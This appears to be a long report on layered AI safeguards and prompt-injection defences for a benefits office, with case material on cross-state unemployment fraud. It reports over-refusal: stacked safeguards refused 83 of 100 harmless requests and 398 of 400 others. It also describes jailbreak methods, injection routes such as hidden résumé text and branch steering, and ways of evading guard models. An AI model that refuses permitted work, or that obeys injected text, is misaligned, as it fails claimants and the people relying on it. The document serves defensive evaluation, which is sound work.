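Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the safeguards on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The safeguards protected Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, two small open models from 2023. Most of the results below are for Vicuna, which they chose as the main target because it is easy to attack. They could only study how failures overlap if the safeguards sometimes failed.

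### What each safeguard stopped alone

The main attack was a *genetic search*, which combines ready-made sentences around a harmful request, keeps the combinations that come closest to working and varies them. In the second attack, a language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt. Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced, and both ran three times on all 100 requests. The table shows the results for Vicuna as percentages. The last column covers 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

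| Safeguard | Genetic search succeeds | Rewriting model succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 | 8 |
| Likelihood filter | 72 | 24 | 8 |
| Oddity check | 74 | 24 | 8 |
| Early probe | 75 | 21 | 15 |
| Middle probe | 73 | 21 | 26 |
| Priming prompt | 75 | 7 | 39 |
| Scrambler | 65 | 19 | 20 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 | 26 |

Against the genetic search, the guard model was by far the best safeguard, and five of the others made no measurable difference. The rewriting model tried only about 24 texts per request, compared with the genetic search's 720, and did worse against everything except the guard, where it succeeded 19% of the time and the genetic search 3%. The guard flagged the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, but the rewriting model reworded the request itself so that it looked harmless.

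Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard is still useful because 81% of the second attack's attempts failed against it. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard may have contributed very little. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard, because searches against a safeguard started from texts already developed on the unprotected model. The priming prompt was useless against the genetic search but cut the second attack's success from 22% to 7%. A buyer who had seen only the first attack would have kept the guard and discarded the priming prompt.

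### Three different questions about overlap

Suppose an attacker wants a model's help forging a payslip, and a likelihood filter and a guard model protect that model. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things a tester could measure.

The first is whether an attacker can reach the same goals past each safeguard. The attacker may use a different text for each one. If one text gets a request to forge a payslip past the filter and another gets it past the guard, that goal counts as reachable past both.

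The second measurement is whether the same input passes both the filter and the guard. The tester shows the guard the text written for the filter. If the guard blocks it, the two safeguards have not failed together. The joint failure formula applies only to this measurement.

The third is how well the attacker does against the assembled stack. He attacks the filter and the guard together, changing his text until it passes both or he gives up.

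These measures can give very different answers. Suppose an attacker achieves all ten of his goals against the filter alone and all ten against the guard alone, but each safeguard stops every text he wrote for the other. The overlap is total by the first measure and zero by the second. Neither result shows how many goals he would achieve with new texts written to pass both, which could be all ten or none. Safeguards can also affect one another when combined. For example, a priming prompt changes the reply that the guard judges.

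### Two attacks agree with no safeguard present

For the first quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded which of the 100 requests got past each safeguard, then calculated the correlation, φ, between the results for each pair of safeguards. The calculation is the same as for ρ in the joint failure formula, but the two safeguards faced different texts. Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. On its own, this looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

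However, runs of the same genetic search on Vicuna with no safeguard also agreed with each other. The three comparisons between these runs gave φ values from 0.56 to 0.66, with an average of 0.62. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, by at most 0.026. The experiment therefore could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from no safeguards.

Most of the agreement between the safeguards came from differences between the requests. Vicuna answers some harmful requests readily and resists others, whichever safeguard surrounds it, much as some inputs were hard for every program in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Adjusting for how often the unprotected model answered each request lowered the average φ for the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards' failures are still far from independent, but these correlations don't help a designer decide which safeguards to combine.

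The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. These low correlations do not show that the guard complements every other safeguard, because it stopped nearly all the texts from the genetic search, which left too few failures to correlate.

### When a correlation of 1 means that nothing happened

To measure the second quantity, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 texts, 100 from the search against each safeguard and 100 from the search against the unprotected model, and tried every text on every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, so the result in both cases was Vicuna's own reply. Their correlation was therefore exactly 1, which isn't evidence that they share weaknesses. The oddity check blocked 7 of the 800 texts, the middle probe 30, and the guard 786.

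A tester can catch this problem by also trying the texts on the unprotected model. The comparison also shows whether a safeguard that blocks many texts is useful. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 texts, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and the probe's results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third quantity, they ran the genetic search against whole stacks on Vicuna. The "predicted" column in the next table is the share of requests that had succeeded against every safeguard in the stack individually. All figures are percentages.

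| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Six, without the guard | 47 | 57 | 65 |
| Likelihood filter and oddity check | 65 | 72 | 72 |
| Early and middle probes | 67 | 75 | 73 |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 67 | 76 | 73 |
| Oddity check and scrambler | 59 | 66 | 65 |

Every stack without the guard let through more attacks than predicted from its members' individual results. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, so the second safeguard added cost but no measurable protection. The stack of six improved on its best member by 7 percentage points, compared with a predicted 17.

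Multiplying the six success rates in the first table gives an expected success rate of 14%, a quarter of the true figure. Part of the error arises because about a quarter of the attacks fail on Vicuna without any safeguards, and multiplying the rates counts the model's own resistance six times.

On Llama 2, 6.3% of attacks got past the six safeguards, compared with a prediction of 1.3% and a rate of 5.3% for the best member alone. None of 300 attempts got past all seven.

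### Honest requests that the stack refused

The full stack on Vicuna refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 60, the number of requests that at least one safeguard refused on its own. The stack refused all 60 of those and 23 more. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions between safeguards, since the priming prompt and the scrambler both change how the model replies and can together cause refusals that neither causes alone.

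The guard by itself let through 9 of 300 attacks and refused 26 harmless requests. All seven safeguards together let through 7 attacks and refused 83 harmless requests. The difference of two attacks could easily be due to chance, but the difference in refusals is far too large for that.

These harmless requests resembled harmful ones, so the stack would probably refuse ordinary benefit claims less often. It refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen because models tend to refuse them wrongly. An office should still measure refusals on its own claims. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of the 100 harmless requests.

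Stacking safeguards does not always impair ordinary use this much. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) put four defences around an AI agent's memory and ran the agent on ordinary conversations. Accuracy did not fall detectably, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points, and token use rose by 4.5%. Two of the four defences never intervened, so this was a mild test of how safeguards interact. Even a single safeguard can impair ordinary use substantially. Bhowmik cites an earlier test in which false alarms from one injection detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

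*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a stack that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and passes the most suspicious 5.5% to a separate classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Because neither component can refuse a request on its own, their false alarms do not simply add up. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

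### Evidence from newer safeguards

Cunningham and colleagues also found some useful diversity. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All three were trained on similar data, so the gain probably came from the probe's access to the protected model's internal representations. An agency that rents a closed model can't add such a probe, because only the vendor has that access.

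Karne (2026) reached a less encouraging result in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, with seven monitors around Google's Gemma 4 31B, a much newer and larger model than Vicuna. Four were guard models, including ones from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI, and three read Gemma's internal representations. Karne wrote each of 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions, and made no other attempt to evade the monitors. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

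Softer wording also made the monitors less likely to flag requests. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them. The best monitor, from OpenAI, missed 153 of these. The stack of all seven missed 184 when Karne held it to the same false-alarm rate, 1% of harmless prompts. To stay within that limit, each monitor in a stack has to flag fewer texts than it could alone, and the others did not catch enough extra requests to compensate. Of the 21 possible pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

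Better training helped more than stacking safeguards. Karne retrained Alibaba's guard on harmful and harmless requests, each written with different degrees of directness. The retrained guard caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma answers, up from 24%.

### Classifiers from the same family or different ones

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked whether it helps to pair safety classifiers that have different architectures. Leong computed suffixes that made one classifier, based on the DeBERTa architecture, label harmful texts as safe. A second classifier monitored the first and raised an alarm when their scores differed sharply.

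Of 49 texts that the attacked classifier passed, Meta's Llama Guard caught 37. Text-Moderation, from the same family as the attacked classifier, caught 46. Together they caught 48, and adding a third classifier caught no more. Across all pairs, whether the classifiers came from the same family explained only 1.1% of the variation in how strongly they disagreed (p = 0.070). The study had only four classifiers, forming six overlapping pairs, so it could have missed a real advantage of mixing families.

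Leong also tried 50 successful suffixes directly on Llama Guard, and none fooled it, but these suffixes were not written to fool both classifiers. When Leong searched on two closely related classifiers at once, with access to the weights of both, 6 of the 13 texts that both had initially flagged then passed both. Leong did not run the same search on classifiers from different families, the test an office choosing between vendors would need.

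### Using transfer to catch attacks

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that relies on transfer. If a jailbreak that works on a large model often works on a small one too, prompts can be tested on the small model first. In this system, a model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 draft replies to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 then checks the drafts, and if it flags more than 15% of them as unsafe, the system blocks the prompt before it reaches the large model.

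The better of the two versions missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than the same guard reading only the prompt. The improvement was 57% for computed suffixes but only 7.7% for a genetic search of the kind Alotaibi and Ahmed used. It wrongly blocked 2% of harmless prompts, the same as the prompt-only guard. It also missed 17.4% fewer attacks on average than the guard reading the large model's full reply, though this varied widely between attacks and models. Checking the drafts took about a second, while waiting for the large model's reply could take minutes.

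The method depends on transfer, so an adaptive attacker would look for a text that works on the large model but not on the small one. Cai and colleagues did not test this attack, but they expect it to be difficult because the models divide text into different tokens, which complicates a search that replaces one token at a time. A person or a language model writing ordinary sentences avoids that obstacle, and anyone can download the small models to check a text in advance. In a benefits office, a model this small may also not understand a claim well enough for a hidden instruction to affect its drafts.

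### What a buyer should ask for

Alotaibi and Ahmed's percentages should not be applied to current products. They tested one stack, in one order, on two small models from 2023, using only single-message jailbreaks and no prompt injection. Karne's results suggest that overlapping failures are not limited to old models, but those tests also concerned harmful requests. The method also works poorly on strong safeguards, because they fail too rarely to provide much data on whether their failures are correlated.

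A vendor that quotes a figure for the diversity of its safeguards should therefore state which attack and which protected model produced it. For example, the guard and the scrambler had a correlation of only 0.05 on Vicuna under the genetic search. A buyer could take this for near-independence without learning that the rewriting model got past the guard six times as often. The vendor should also report how closely two runs of the same attack agree with no safeguard present, since 0.6 may be no higher than that baseline.

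Even if the correlation between the safeguards' failures is well documented, the buyer still needs to test attacks on the full stack and on its best single safeguard, as with a panel of judges. The buyer also needs to measure the share of honest cases that each of the two refuses, using the model and instructions that will decide real claims.

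## Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

The safeguards in that stack are meant to recognise hostile text or make the protected model resist it, and an office that adds a second vendor's model has much the same aim. Another approach assumes that hostile text will fool the model and limits what can happen next. The office decides which actions are possible before any model reads the claimant's file, and nothing in the file can add new ones.

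*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, the main example of this approach. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zürich, one of its developers, explains the reasoning in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*. An agent receives only text and has to work out which parts are instructions and which are data. Models have improved at this, he says, but are "still very, very far from being reliable". In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the system as a break from two and a half years of very little progress.

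### One claim traced through CaMeL

CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The *planner* decides which tools to use, such as one that makes payments, but never receives text from outside. The *quarantined model* reads that text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how the parts fit together.

Suppose a caseworker asks the system to check the employer's letter on a claim and, if the job ended before the claim began, to pay this week's benefit. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

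1. The planner receives the caseworker's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program that opens the letter, obtains the date the job ended and compares it with the start of the claim. If the job ended earlier, the program pays the account in the office's records. Otherwise it sends the claim to a caseworker.
2. An *interpreter*, which is conventional software, runs this program. It opens the letter and gives the text, including any pale sentence below the signature, to the quarantined model with the question of when the job ended.
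3. The quarantined model returns a date. The interpreter stores it without showing it to the planner.
4. The interpreter tags the date with its source, the letter, and with a list of who may read it. Anything calculated from the date gets the same tag.
5. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a *policy*, a small function that the office's engineers have written. It receives the proposed payment, the amount, the account number and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

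If the pale sentence contains an instruction to pay a different account, the plan has no step that would carry it out. Even if a carelessly written plan took the account number from the letter, the number would be tagged as coming from the letter, and a policy that accepts only account numbers from the office's records would block the payment.

### Why the vendor matters less

This protection doesn't depend on who made the quarantined model or how often injections fool it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a version of this for an agent that answers an email and also has access to private notes. Without tags, an injection can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer, which the plan then sends. Tags stop any such message from going out, and the proof holds even if the model obeys every injection or behaves in any other way. An attack therefore gains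 nothing by transferring to every vendor's model. The proof is for one particular plan, and it doesn't rule out that an attacker who can see the contents of blocked messages may learn something about the notes. The office should therefore not tell claimants in detail what it blocked.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect on five models, running 949 attacks on each. They used the tasks in AgentDojo, which simulate office work, banking, messaging and travel booking, and divided each task among several agents. The table gives success rates in percent.

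| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL reduced the largest difference in success rate between models from 36 percentage points to half a point. The researchers had configured no policies, so the reduction came entirely from separating the planner from outside text.

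All the remaining successful attacks occurred when one agent passed work to another. In a demonstration with three agents, all running CaMeL correctly, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants had no effect on the agent that read the database. But the coordinating agent put the retrieved text into its message to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending data between agents through a separate channel that planners cannot read, and no attack then succeeded on any of the five models. A state could easily recreate the problem by connecting one vendor's intake system to another vendor's payment system, even if both vendors had secured their own products.

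The barrier also depends on the interpreter's tags being right. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of them. Suppose a program marks a claimant as "eligible", then changes this to "ineligible" if the letter shows that he still works. If the letter does not show this, "eligible" remains but carries no tag from the letter, even though it depends on the letter's contents. A policy that checks for the tag would then miss the dependence. Changing vendors would not help, because every model would use the same interpreter. But this is a fault in ordinary software, which engineers can find and repair. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and gave computer-checked proofs that it propagates tags correctly.

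### The fraudster is the rightful payee

CaMeL works best against an outsider who wants to redirect someone else's money. A benefits fraudster instead wants the office to pay the usual amount to the account it has on file for him, and the plan in the example already contains that payment. If the pale sentence gets the quarantined model to return an earlier date than the correct one, the plan takes the branch that pays, and the payment passes a policy that checks the amount and the account.

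In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this *branch steering*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their planner has to allow for what might appear there, so its programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker cannot add an action to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices.

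A second model can help at this point by checking the first one's reading of the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried this with an independent model, because adversarial inputs often transfer poorly between dissimilar models. They also showed how to attack this check, by altering an advertisement's pixels so that the first model gives an answer that passes the second model's check. For the steps that the plan leaves to a model, the office is therefore again relying on its models to fail on different inputs.

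FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, has an option that lets yes-or-no answers drawn from untrusted text pass a policy, because such small answers can have only limited influence. Its developers left the option off in their tests. The reasoning may suit an assistant that sorts email, but in a benefits office a single yes or no can be the whole decision.

The office could write a stricter policy that denies any payment whose conditions depend on the claimant's documents. CaMeL's tags are designed to follow a value into the conditions it affects, which would make such a rule possible. Neither the fraudster's date nor an honest claimant's could then trigger a payment, and every claim that depended on a letter would go to a caseworker.

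### Tasks that the barrier prevents

Strict policies have the same effect in tests. AgentDojo records both how many attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent completes. The table includes the published result for CaMeL with GPT-4o and two later reruns by other teams. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes the published result beside its own measurement of the undefended model.

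| System | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL, published result | 53.6% | 0% |
| CaMeL, rerun for SecureClaw | 29.9% | 0 of 629 |
| CaMeL on banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL on banking tasks, GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |

The banking figures come from Garby and colleagues, who ran 16 tasks three times each and counted only the attacked runs that finished. The policies blocked almost half of the harmless tasks that the agent had completed without them. The developers of another system, TypeGuard, saw a similar fall in the number of AgentDojo's messaging tasks completed, from 15 of 21 to 8, and remarked that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". They suggest asking the user, who in a benefits office would be a caseworker, to confirm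 such steps.

One of the attacks that succeeded with the policies off began with a user asking the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so that it could carry out any instruction the file might contain. This removed the planner's protection, because the attacker's text then determined which branches ran. An office can avoid this by never giving the system such an open-ended request.

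CaMeL loses some tasks even when it enforces no policies. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures arose because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data, so it could not add a step when a result required one.

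Newer systems try to recover some of these tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an agent that still chooses its actions one at a time. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, but let through a few attacks, while CaMeL let through none. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its policies throughout. Its planner practises on an artificial bank account before it uses the real one. The planner is also allowed to *endorse* certain outside data, by declaring in advance that the program can treat, say, the amount on a particular bill as trusted. Without this permission, completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

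A benefits office might lose less than these figures suggest. AgentDojo's requests vary, and the planner writes a new program for each. An office handles the same few kinds of claim thousands of times, so its engineers could write one program for each kind, test it on old claims and do without the planner. The office has little need for an agent that can solve arbitrary tasks, and Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from doing so.

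The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear, because the attacks were easy to stop. None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, even with no defence. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also stopped every attack with a simple filter, in which a model deletes suspicious instructions from everything the agent reads, and their agent still completed 74% of harmless tasks. They conclude that AgentDojo needs stronger attacks. The filter works only when its model detects the attack, and an adaptive attacker would look for wording that it misses. CaMeL can deny a payment to the wrong account without detecting the attack. This is a better reason to prefer it than any of the test scores, which on their own would favour the filter.

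### ResumeShield's fence around the applicant's text

Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, applies the idea of separation to a single kind of document, the résumé that an employer's AI scores. The job resembles a benefits office's, since the person under assessment supplies the text. ResumeShield processes each résumé in four stages:

1. It keeps only the text that a reader would see, which removes white type, zero-size type and hidden comments.
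2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces foreign letters that imitate Latin ones.
3. It blanks out phrases that resemble instructions to the evaluator.
4. It puts what remains between two markers, and the employer's own instructions tell the model that everything between them is data and that it must never follow instructions there.

Barach calls the markers a fence. The program first deletes any copies of them from the résumé so that an applicant cannot close the fence early. A separate detector scores each file and can send it to a person.

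The test used 104 invented résumés, 72 of which contained an injection. Half of the injections used well-known wording, and the other half paraphrased it to avoid the filters. An attack counted as successful if it changed the résumé's outcome.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Blanking out instructions only | 61.1% |
| Removing hidden text only | 33.3% |
| All three filters, no fence | 16.7% |
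| Fence only | 0% |
| Filters and fence | 0% |

The two zeros follow from the way Barach built the test, which replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed any instruction outside the fence and ignored any inside it. Barach acknowledges this and expects some attacks to succeed against a real model, but maintains that the ranking will hold and that the fence will prove more valuable than the filters. The test cannot establish that. If a real model obeyed fenced instructions more than one time in six, the filters would be the better defence.

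Results for a similar technique suggest that this could easily happen. *Spotlighting* also marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, it lowered attack success on GPT-4o from 58% to 42% in AgentDojo but did not lower it in another collection, Agent Security Bench. GPT-4o is an old model and these were not résumés, but the results show that a model can still follow instructions in outside text when that text is marked.

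A fence therefore depends on the vendor in a way that CaMeL does not, because the model that makes the decision still reads everything the applicant wrote, and its training determines how reliably it treats the marked text as data. An office would get closer to CaMeL's protection by having a model fill in a few fixed fields, such as the employer's name and the last day of work, and having conventional software apply the benefit rules to them. The model could not return a recommendation, though it could still return a wrong date.

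The rest of ResumeShield is useful whether or not the fence works. The detector caught 68 of the 72 injections. The four it missed were all paraphrases in visible text, so an applicant could avoid detection only by leaving the instruction where a person might read it. It raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Processing takes less than a millisecond per document. However, the first version does not handle Word files or PDFs, and the hidden text in court filings was in PDFs.

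### False statements that every model reads correctly

Barach excludes false claims in visible text from ResumeShield's task. A model that takes such a claim into account is working as intended. More elaborate designs have the same gap. Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded against Randori, both on the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it specifies. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request, which the agent read correctly and paid. Garby and colleagues point out that tags could have prevented this only by blocking every payment based on a file. The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and treats it as outside what the system is meant to prevent.

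The man who still has a job can instead leave out the pale sentence and write a false last day of work in ordinary black type. The quarantined model extracts the date, the interpreter tags it, and the plan issues the payment. A panel of models from three vendors does no better, because each correctly reads the same false date. If the models have no other evidence, the probability that each one fails is close to 1, and so is the probability that they all fail together. Improving their reading accuracy would make them agree on the false date more reliably.

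Most of the applicants whom Zhang and colleagues found hiding text in their résumés had also hidden content rather than instructions. The researchers suggest that content may be more reliable, because a hidden claim of ten years' experience counts towards the score in almost any screening system, while an instruction works only if the system has a particular weakness. Barach cites this as a finding, but it is a hypothesis, since Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the hidden text affected any decisions.

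Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a related trick. They had two models rank ten equally qualified applicants for a technical support job, and added one sentence to one résumé. The sentence either praised the applicant without giving any new qualification or told the model to rank him above the others. The table shows how often his rank improved.

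| Model | Praise only | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 59.7% |

On DeepSeek's model, empty praise worked as well as an instruction and moved the applicant up about four places on average. On GPT-4o-mini, the instruction worked far better than the praise. Content is therefore not always more reliable than an instruction, at least when the content is praise. Baxi and colleagues did not test invented qualifications.

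Praise and false details call for different defences. The models reacted very differently to praise, so a second vendor could help against it. An office that extracts only fixed fields would also discard praise, because it fits none of them. Extraction would still let through an invented qualification or a false date, because each belongs in one of the fields.

In the hiring experiment, applicants were competing for the same places, so each gained less from adding the sentence as more of them did it. On DeepSeek's model, the advantage had almost disappeared once about eight in ten were using it. Benefit claimants do not compete for places, so a false statement that works for one can work for a thousand more, until the office compares it with something the claimant did not write, such as an employer's wage reports in official records.

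## Benefit claims: fraud across separate state systems and a worked three-vendor office

During the COVID-19 pandemic, fraudsters in the United States used the same identities to file unemployment claims in many states at once, and many of those states paid. More than fifty agencies run the country's unemployment insurance, each under its own laws and with its own computer system. The frauds show that separately built systems can accept the same false claim, but they are not evidence of transfer between language models, because audits of the losses do not mention such models or adversarial inputs.

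### One Social Security number, forty states

In *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (2022), Carolyn Hantz, who oversaw audits for the Labor Department's inspector general, added up the suspect payments made between March 2020 and April 2022. The $45.6 billion was about 5% of estimated pandemic unemployment funding.

| Reason for suspicion | Social Security numbers | Suspect payments |
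|---|---|---|
| Paid by more than one state | 991,793 | $28.97 billion |
| Suspicious email account | 1,714,188 | $16.27 billion |
| Number of a federal prisoner | not given | $0.27 billion |
| Number of a dead person | 205,766 | $0.14 billion |

A worker could lawfully collect pandemic benefits from only one state, yet Social Security numbers used to collect from several states accounted for 63% of the total. An earlier memo, *The Employment and Training Administration (ETA) Needs to Ensure State Workforce Agencies* (Hantz, 2021), gives the most extreme example. Someone used one Social Security number to file in 40 states, and 29 of them paid a total of $222,532, or about $7,700 each.

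Not all of these suspect payments were fraudulent. DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2025), an audit for the inspector general's office, followed up on 181 claimants who had filed in several states. The ten agencies involved had paid them $1.6 million and confirmed fraud in 25% of it. That share cannot be applied to the full $29 billion, because the inspector general had picked agencies with high payments per suspect claimant and the auditors did not verify the agencies' findings. By September 2022, the inspector general's investigations had led to charges against more than 1,000 people, according to DOL OIG (2022).

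### Why separate systems did not help

Each state could pay a claim without checking with the others. Nationally, this worked like the rule that any model may approve a claim, except that a fraudster collected a separate payment for each approval. Each additional independent system therefore gave him another chance to be paid. Suppose each state stops a false claim 80% of the time, independently of the others. A fraudster who files in 40 states can then expect eight payments, and the chance that all 40 refuse is about 1 in 7,500.

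The states also relied on the same personal data. *Evermore Statement on Doge Tweets* (2025) attributes claims with strange dates in the Labor Department's records to identities that were probably stolen in earlier breaches, such as the one at the credit bureau Equifax. A stolen name, number and date of birth are genuine, so they match official records whichever state checks them and whatever software it uses. Three models that correctly read the same false date in an employer's letter have the same problem.

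Some states had faults of their own. One processed claims without running them through its fraud-screening program and paid more than $191 million to claimants who had also collected benefits elsewhere and may have been ineligible. But even a state whose software worked perfectly could not tell from its own files that someone had used the same number in 39 other states.

### What cross-matching caught

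States could get that information from the Integrity Data Hub, which their national association runs. Route Fifty's *Data matching flags suspicious unemployment claims* (2021) explains that the hub stores claims from participating states and compares each state's claims with all the others'. About a dozen states used it before the pandemic. By April 2021, all but one state had signed an agreement to take part, and 32 used it consistently.

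In one week that month, the hub checked 1.5 million claims from 31 states. It marked 26,000 bank accounts, 18,000 postal addresses, 15,600 Social Security numbers and 13,000 email addresses as suspicious (Kanowitz, 2021, *Detecting unemployment fraud across state lines*). The bank accounts are especially useful evidence because a fraudster can use a different stolen identity for every claim but has to collect the money somewhere, and opening a new account each time takes work.

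By February 2021 the hub had prevented about $243 million in improper payments. That is less than 1% of the $28.97 billion in suspect multistate payments, although the larger figure covers a longer period. In *COVID-19*, Hantz (2023) tested the hub against data that the inspector general had obtained by subpoena. For September 2020, using the same 19 states and the same threshold for suspicion, the inspector general's analysts found 1,851 suspect multistate claims. The hub had flagged 735 of them, or 39.7%.

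Uneven participation by states weakened the hub further, and the Labor Department said it had no power to make them take part. The 2025 audit found that California and Florida had not adopted the multistate check and that technical problems had prevented Texas from completing it. When a large state doesn't submit its claims, no other state can check for duplicates there through the hub. Consultants who studied the hub for the department also found that many states submitted only new claims and left out continuing ones.

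States had similar trouble with prison records. According to DOL OIG's *COVID-19* (2026), many could not promptly check claims against the Social Security Administration's list of prisoners, so payments made under prisoners' Social Security numbers probably went undetected. The list was accurate enough to be useful, but the states' technology and staffing delayed their access to it.

Fraud has continued since the pandemic. In fiscal year 2025, six states that together pay nearly $19 billion a year in benefits made more than $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, according to the Department of Labor (2026). State officials surveyed for the National Academy of Social Insurance's *State Approaches to Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity Brief* (2026) said fraudsters change their methods as safeguards improve.

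A federal rule has given officials easier access to states' claims data since 16 November 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Labor Department Eyes Sharper Unemployment Fraud Checks*. The Department of Labor had proposed that states must disclose the data when federal officials request it for oversight or audits. The rule should help investigators trace fraud across states, but it does not require states to compare claims before they pay. A Senate bill introduced in March would require data matching and identity checks, according to Congress.wiki's *Stop Unemployment Fraud Act*.

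### Altered accounts in a contract dispute

Fraudsters may now also use AI to alter supporting documents. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between federal agencies and contractors, found that someone may have used Grok to change the financial statements of a company called Venergy (Washington Technology, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, 2026). Venergy wanted about $4.23 million from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for delaying a contract. In its audited statements for three years, white boxes hid lists of its contracts and its earnings from them.

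As a penalty, the board dismissed the $4.23 million claim. It concluded that if VA had not noticed the changes, VA would have had to defend against a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million.

There is little evidence that AI played any part. Drawing a white box requires only an ordinary PDF editor. Venergy's chief executive testified that a former employee who was keen on Grok had access to the chief executive's PDF-editing account, but did not know whether the former employee had altered the files.

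VA found out because its expert could not reconcile the statements with information that VA had received earlier, which is the more useful detail for a benefits office. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told the reporters that detecting AI fraud now depends on whistleblowers or on forgeries bad enough for a person to notice, and that better tools will make detection harder. A more skilful forgery would still have conflicted with VA's earlier information unless the forger knew what that information was.

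### An invented office with three vendors

The following hypothetical office uses models from vendors A, B and C. A fraudster has written a text that always makes A recommend payment. It also works on B and on C, each with probability t and independently of the other. The table uses t = 0.1 and t = 0.6, and the Gray Swan replay found transfer rates below 0.1 and above 0.6.

| How the office decides | Chance that the fraud succeeds | t = 0.1 | t = 0.6 |
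|---|---|---|---|
| Any model may approve | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Random assignment to one model | (1 + 2t) / 3 | 40% | 73% |
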